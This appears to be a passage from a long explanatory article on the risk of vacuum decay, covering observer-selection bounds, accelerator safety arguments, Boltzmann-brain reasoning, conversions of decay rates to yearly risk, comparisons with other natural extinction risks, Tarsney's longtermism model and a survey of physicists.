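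Critics often reply that we should treat ourselves as a random choice from all possible observers, not only those who actually exist. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) explains that this assumption completely cancels the doomsday argument. It would strengthen Tegmark and Bostrom's limit, however, because a universe with few catastrophes contains more observers than one with many, so our survival would again count as evidence for a long T.

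### The risk from accelerators

Tegmark and Bostrom also used their result to repair the safety argument for accelerators. They relied on the Brookhaven review's claim that any such disaster would occur naturally at least 1,000 times as often as an accelerator would cause it. If natural catastrophes happen less than once per billion years, the risk from accelerators is below 10^-12 per year, which they called "reassuringly small".

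Kent disputed both the number and the description. He noted that under the review's most conservative assumptions, natural disasters need only be ten times as frequent as artificial ones, which would raise the limit to 10^-10. Nobody had shown that the chance of those assumptions being right was small compared with 10^-12.

For vacuum decay alone, the selection effect weakens the bound surprisingly little. A T of 1.1 billion years implies about 13 catastrophes, on average, over the age of the universe. With 10^47 natural collisions in that time, each could have a chance of about 10^-46 of triggering decay, so the total risk from RHIC's planned collisions would be a few times 10^-35. This is about ten times the figure that Jaffe and colleagues obtained by ignoring selection. The factors of 1,000 and ten seem to come from strangelets, for which the result depends heavily on assumptions about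 how they form and move.

An annual risk of 10^-12 corresponds to 0.006 expected deaths per year in a population of 6 billion. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, had already compared such figures with the rules for radiation hazards and concluded that, to be consistent with those rules, the highest acceptable annual risk would be about 10^-15. That limit gives no weight to future generations, and he thought that including them could justify a limit many orders of magnitude stricter.

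It is also doubtful that any argument can establish a risk as low as 10^-12. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out that RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed the flaw in its safety case, and that their correction depends on disputed reasoning about observers and a complex model of planet formation. They estimate that many scientific arguments have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious error, which is a billion times larger than the risk in question. The actual risk therefore depends mostly on how likely disaster would be if the argument were wrong.

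### Page's case for an early end

The physicist Don Page used the typicality premise to argue that the vacuum must decay fairly soon. In an empty universe whose expansion keeps accelerating, random fluctuations should very occasionally assemble a conscious observer, known as a Boltzmann brain. Stars burn out, so a given region produces only a finite number of ordinary observers, but it would produce an unlimited number of Boltzmann brains if it lasted for ever. Almost all of them would have disordered experiences. Our experiences are orderly, which would be extraordinarily unlikely if we were typical observers in such a universe.

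Page (2006), in *Is Our Universe Likely to Decay within 20 Billion Years?*, proposed that vacuum decay prevents this. The volume of an expanding region eventually grows at a rate of 3H, where H is the final expansion rate of the universe. To keep the total number of Boltzmann brains finite, bubbles must destroy space faster than expansion creates it. In units where the speed of light is one, bubbles eventually reach a given place at a rate of 4πγ/(3H³), and this exceeds 3H only if

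γ > 9H⁴/(4π)

With the measured expansion rate, this lower limit on γ gives the universe an even chance of ending within 19 billion years, and a present risk of at least one in 100 billion per year. Page also set an upper limit about a thousand times higher, because faster decay would make it surprising that we arose so late. Tegmark and Bostrom use essentially the same reasoning, and their limit allows the decay rate that Page proposed.

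The calculated decay rate of the Higgs vacuum is hundreds of powers of ten too low for Page's purpose. Boddy and Carroll (2013), in *Can the Higgs Boson Save Us From the Menace of the Boltzmann Brains?*, calculated that for the vacuum to decay fast enough, the top quark's pole mass would have to be about 178 GeV, 5.6 standard deviations above the value measured at the time. The newer value of 172.57 GeV makes the mismatch slightly larger. As Page acknowledged, the decay rate would also have to fall in a narrow range for no obvious reason.

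Page's conclusion depends heavily on how one counts observers. In a universe that expands for ever, ordinary observers and Boltzmann brains may both be infinite in number, and physicists disagree about how to compare them. Page counted those within a region that expands with the universe, and conceded that this choice might be wrong. Boddy and Carroll also considered counting only what lies within reach of a single observer. By that rule, the vacuum only has to decay before a Boltzmann brain is likely to form nearby. To avoid an excess of whole Earths formed by fluctuations, it must decay within about exp(10^92) times the present expansion time, according to *Vacua Morghulis* (2016). Single brains would form sooner, but a vacuum lasting 10^227 years would still decay before one was likely to appear.

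Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, later argued that the real issue is unreliable evidence, not typicality. If a theory implies that most observers with our memories and evidence are random fluctuations, it also implies that this evidence is unreliable, so nobody could have good reason to believe the theory. He also argued that accelerating expansion alone may not produce Boltzmann brains, in which case the vacuum would not need to decay to prevent them.

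## Vacuum decay in estimates of background existential risk

Estimating background risk, the yearly probability that natural causes will end the human species, requires a yearly risk for each hazard. For vacuum decay, a fourth-root lifetime of 10^161 years corresponds to a risk of about 10^-616 a year, not the 10^-161 obtained by dividing one by the lifetime. Both numbers are negligible, but the calculation holds only if the Standard Model is right up to very high energies. If it is wrong, the best available upper limit is Tegmark and Bostrom's, about 10^-9 a year.

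### From a decay rate to a yearly risk

A bubble can arrive this year only if it formed in the region of spacetime that our past light cone gains this year. The yearly risk is therefore γ multiplied by the volume of that region.

Until dark energy became important, the volume of our past light cone grew as t⁴, where t is the age of the universe, so each year added a fraction 4/t of the existing volume. At the present age of 13.8 billion years, that fraction is about 3 × 10^-10, and dark energy has so far changed it only slightly. Andreassen and colleagues put the probability that a bubble has already formed in our past light cone at 10^-606, which makes this year's risk about 3 × 10^-616. The rate that Baratella and colleagues published in December 2024 gives a yearly risk of about 10^-878. Neither group stated a yearly risk, so both yearly figures are converted from their results.

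The yearly risk of vacuum decay depends on the age of the universe, t, so 1/τ is the wrong estimate. In units of years and light-years, the spacetime volume of our past light cone grows by roughly t³ each year. The decay rate per unit of that volume, γ, is 1/τ⁴, so the yearly risk is about t³/τ⁴. This would equal 1/τ only if the universe were as old as τ, and today it is smaller by a factor of (τ/t)³, or about 450 powers of ten.

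Because the expansion is accelerating, the risk will never grow that large. Far enough back in time, the light cone's cross-section approaches a sphere of radius 1/H, where H is the final expansion rate and the speed of light is one. Each further year then adds one more slice of that size, and the yearly risk settles at

4πγ / (3H³)

Page used this expression, and it explains why Buttazzo and colleagues found such different lifetimes with and without continued acceleration. The sphere has a radius of about 17.5 billion light-years and a volume of 2 × 10^31 cubic light-years, roughly ten times the volume that the light cone now gains in a year. The annual risk therefore rises to about 10^-615 for the 2018 rate, or 10^-877 for the 2024 rate, and then remains constant.

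Errors in the measured inputs shift these exponents by hundreds, but not by enough to make vacuum decay a meaningful part of background existential risk. Even the highest decay rate that Chigusa and colleagues found in 2017 corresponds to a risk of about 10^-75 a year.

### Comparison with other natural risks

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) put an upper limit on the total risk of human extinction from all natural causes, without listing them, in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. They assumed a constant yearly extinction rate μ, so the probability of surviving t years is exp(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be one in a million, so they considered higher rates almost impossible. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be one in ten. The genus *Homo* is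 about 2 million years old, and the same one-in-ten standard gives it a limit of 1 in 870,000 a year.

Only survivors can make this calculation, so it may suffer from an observation selection effect. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors modelled this by adding a step that early humans had to take before they could study their own past, such as the development of language or science. If extinctions were frequent, most groups that reached this step would have done so unusually quickly and would find that they had only a short history. Tegmark and Bostrom's argument from Earth's formation date uses the same logic. When the step has a constant chance of happening each year, the selection effect weakens the limits by less than a factor of two, however small that chance is.

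The method fails if the step always takes close to 200,000 years, because every observer would then find a long history whatever the extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this is implausible because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

They also checked their limits against the fossil record of other species. Mammal species typically go extinct at rates between 0.023 and 1.8 per million years, which is consistent with the limits for humans. This check works for asteroids and volcanoes, but not for vacuum decay, which would destroy the fossil record and any observers.

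The available figures rest on different evidence and cover different events:

| Source | Yearly risk | Evidence | Events covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreassen and colleagues, revised version (converted) | about 10^-616 | particle masses and couplings measured by 2017, extrapolated with the Standard Model | spontaneous decay of the Higgs vacuum |
| Baratella and colleagues (converted) | about 10^-878 | the same, with newer measurements | the same |
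| Tegmark and Bostrom | below 10^-9, at 99.9% confidence | Earth's formation date and the history of planet formation | vacuum decay from any natural cause |
| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues | below 1 in 14,000 (nearly certain); below 1 in 870,000 (likely) | how long humans and their genus have survived | extinction from any natural cause that has not become more frequent |

Even at its upper limit of 10^-9, vacuum decay would make up only about 0.1% of a total risk of 1 in 870,000. The true total could be lower, which would make that share larger. If humans had the lowest of the mammal extinction rates, the share would be about 4%, although critics dispute the method behind that rate. At the calculated decay rates, the share is effectively zero. The survival limits already include every natural cause, so adding vacuum decay to them would count it twice.

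Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list vacuum collapse as a possible catastrophe with a frequency of less than once per billion years, citing Tegmark and Bostrom. They also list asteroids at least 5 km across (once per 6 million years), flood basalts, or vast outpourings of lava (once per 32 million), supernovae (once per 100 million) and gamma-ray bursts (once per 170 million). Those four figures are estimates of frequency, but the figure for vacuum collapse is only an upper limit, so its true frequency could be much lower.

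### Very long horizons

A risk of 10^-9 a year hardly matters over a century, but it might matter to a civilisation that lasted for billions of years. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney presents a model in which such a risk could have a large effect. He compares spending $1 million on public health now with spending it on raising the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years.

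The benefit of the second grant lasts until an "exogenous nullifying event" makes it irrelevant. This could be a later catastrophe that would have ended civilisation anyway, or the rise of another civilisation that would have replaced a lost one. Tarsney gives vacuum decay as an example. He uses "exogenous" to mean only that the event does not depend on which grant the donor chose, so the term includes self-destructive wars, which Tegmark and Bostrom's use of the word excludes.

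If humans eventually settle other stars, the expected value of the survival grant is

EV = p · ∫ [v_e + v_s · n(s(t − t_l))] · exp(−rt) dt

The integral runs from t = 0, a thousand years from now, to 10^14 years, when the last stars burn out. The survival grant raises the probability of survival by p, which Tarsney sets at 2 × 10^-14. Civilisation produces value at rate v_e on Earth and v_s around each settled star. Settlers set out at time t_l and travel at speed s, a tenth of the speed of light. The number of stars within the distance they have covered is n. The factor exp(−rt) is the probability that no nullifying event has happened yet, where r is the yearly rate of such events. The unit of value is the benefit of the health grant, so the survival grant is better if EV is above one.

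Tarsney does not choose a value for r or give a separate rate for vacuum decay. He argues that r is probably below 10^-2, partly because the most pessimistic estimate he found in the academic literature, by the astronomer Martin Rees, is a 50% chance that humanity survives the century, or a risk of about 0.7% a year. Most other published estimates imply an r of at least 10^-4. Tarsney assumes that replacement civilisations arise at most once per million years, and sees no clear reason to exclude an r of 10^-20 or less.

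The table shows his results for several values of r, along with those of a simpler model in which humans never leave the solar system and civilisation ends within 500 million years.

| r per year | EV with interstellar settlement | EV without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-4 | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 10^-6 | 4.7 × 10^7 | 0.012 |
| 10^-8 | 4.5 × 10^11 | 1.2 |
| 10^-9 | 4.4 × 10^15 | 4.7 |
| 10^-10 | 4.4 × 10^19 | 5.9 |
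| 0 | about 2 × 10^34 * | 6 |

The asterisk marks a figure recalculated from Tarsney's parameters. He gives 10^57, which does not follow from them. He warns against taking his figure seriously because the model ignores the expansion of the universe, and that warning also applies to the recalculated figure.

If vacuum decay were the only remaining nullifying event and humans settled other stars, a decay rate r of 10^-9 would make the survival grant about 4 × 10^18 times less valuable than a rate near zero would. This is because the number of settled stars grows roughly as the cube of time, which makes the total value proportional to 1/r⁴ when r is small. If humans stayed in the solar system, the same difference in rate would reduce the value by only about a fifth.

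Neither result changes which grant is better. With settlement, the survival grant is better whenever r is below 1.35 × 10^-4, a threshold over 100,000 times higher than the limit on vacuum decay. Other nullifying events are also likely to be far more frequent than vacuum decay. If they happen once per million years, adding a vacuum-decay risk of 10^-9 lowers the expected value by less than half a per cent.

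The risk of vacuum decay could matter to a civilisation that had removed nearly every other danger. Tarsney expects settling other star systems to protect against almost all natural catastrophes, since an asteroid or supernova cannot destroy every settled system. It would offer little protection against vacuum decay, because a bubble would expand through one system after another at almost the speed of light. A bubble that destroyed one settlement would eventually reach the others, except those so far away that the universe's accelerating expansion had cut them off from it.

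Even then, 10^-9 should not be treated as a minimum for r, because it is an upper limit and the true rate may be zero. Tarsney points out that when r is uncertain, its lowest possible values dominate the expected value of the distant future. Assigning equal probability to 10^-9 and zero gives an expected value of about 10^34, half the value for zero. The limit would therefore drastically reduce the expected value of the far future only for someone almost certain that the true rate was close to it. Page's argument about Boltzmann brains is a reason to expect a rate within a few powers of ten of the limit, but it depends on a disputed way of counting observers.

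### If the calculation is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's warning about flawed arguments for tiny risks applies to the figure of 10^-616 too, and they express it as a formula in *Probing the Improbable*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument about its probability is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) · P(A) + P(X|not A) · P(not A)

A scientific calculation gives only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. When that number is tiny, most of the total probability comes from the second term, the probability that the argument is unsound and the catastrophe happens anyway. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same point to the Large Hadron Collider, where the physicist Michelangelo Mangano had spoken of a probability below 10^-40 of a black-hole disaster.

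For vacuum decay, suppose that the calculation has an even chance of being unsound, and use 10^-9 for the yearly risk if it is:

P(X) = 0.5 × 10^-616 + 0.5 × 10^-9 ≈ 5 × 10^-10

The first term contributes nothing to the total, which would be the same if the calculated risk were 10^-878. More precise measurements of the top quark can therefore change the total only by changing how much one trusts the calculation or the limit.

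However, 5 × 10^-10 is an upper bound, not an estimate. Tegmark and Bostrom's figure is a confidence limit, which does not give the average rate to expect if the calculation fails. Finding that average requires deciding how plausible each possible rate is. Someone who considered every power of ten from 10^-99 to 10^-9 equally likely would expect an average rate of about 5 × 10^-12, and P(X) would be half of that.

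The outcome also depends on how the calculation fails. A purely mathematical error would have to be enormous to matter, since γ would need to rise by about 870 powers of ten to bring the 2024 figure up to 10^-9. The corrections that Andreassen and colleagues made in 2018 changed γ by 90 powers of ten. Crude approximations can produce errors of the necessary size. *On the renormalization-group analysis of the SM* (2025) shows that with only one-loop running of every coupling, the formula for the light-cone probability gives about 10^100, which would mean that the vacuum should have decayed long ago. Current calculations use three-loop running, and the results of separate groups using similar inputs differ by far less, so an undetected error of this size seems unlikely.

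The Standard Model itself is much more likely to fail at high energies. If new physics speeds up the decay, the limit of 10^-9 is the only remaining constraint on the risk, but if it makes the vacuum stable, the risk is zero. Doubting the calculation therefore does not always mean expecting a higher risk.

### What physicists believe

Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, asked 105 researchers how likely it is that the present vacuum is metastable. Twenty replied, 17 of whom had published on vacuum decay. The average answer was 45.6%, with a standard deviation of 33.7 percentage points.

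The answers behind this average fall into three groups. Seven physicists gave 70% to 95%, mainly because the Standard Model predicts metastability with the measured masses. Another seven gave 10% or less, and many of them suspected that undiscovered physics makes the vacuum stable. The other six answered 50%, often to say that nobody can know, and one of those who answered 10% gave a similar reason. Stone and colleagues found that 14 of the 20 physicists agreed in their explanations that the Standard Model predicts metastability but is probably wrong or incomplete at high energies.

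The survey is therefore evidence that P(A) is well below one, but it cannot give a precise value. Fewer than one in five invitees took part, and the organisers did not claim that the replies represented the field. Some physicists declined because they feared the media would present the results as a warning about current experiments. The question also covered every kind of lower-energy vacuum, not only the one that the Higgs calculation predicts. Two respondents argued that most physical systems have several minima.

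Most of the doubt in these replies implies a lower risk. Taken literally, the average gives a 54.4% chance that the vacuum is stable and will never decay. The danger is that the vacuum is metastable and decays much faster than calculated. The survey did not ask about this, although one respondent argued that the tunnelling rate is probably high. If half of the remaining 45.6% belonged to this case, the ceiling on the yearly risk would be about 2 × 10^-10, less than half the figure from the even split.

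Stone and colleagues also asked how likely it was that arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger the decay of a metastable vacuum. The average answer was 18.8%, but 11 of the 20 respondents said 0% and five said 90% or more. Those five reasoned that such technology could do anything the laws of physics allow. Respondents suggested that particle accelerators as large as the Sun or artificial black holes might trigger the decay.

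Four respondents who chose 0% argued that if vacuum decay could be triggered, natural events would already have triggered it. This is the survivorship argument that Tegmark and Bostrom criticised. Strumia's calculation is a better reason for a low answer, but it covers only particle collisions.

Vacuum decay triggered deliberately or by accident is not part of background risk, and the limit of 10^-9 does not cover methods of triggering it that have no natural counterpart. Triggered decay would still count towards r in Tarsney's model. For a civilisation that survived for billions of years, it could be a much greater danger than spontaneous decay.
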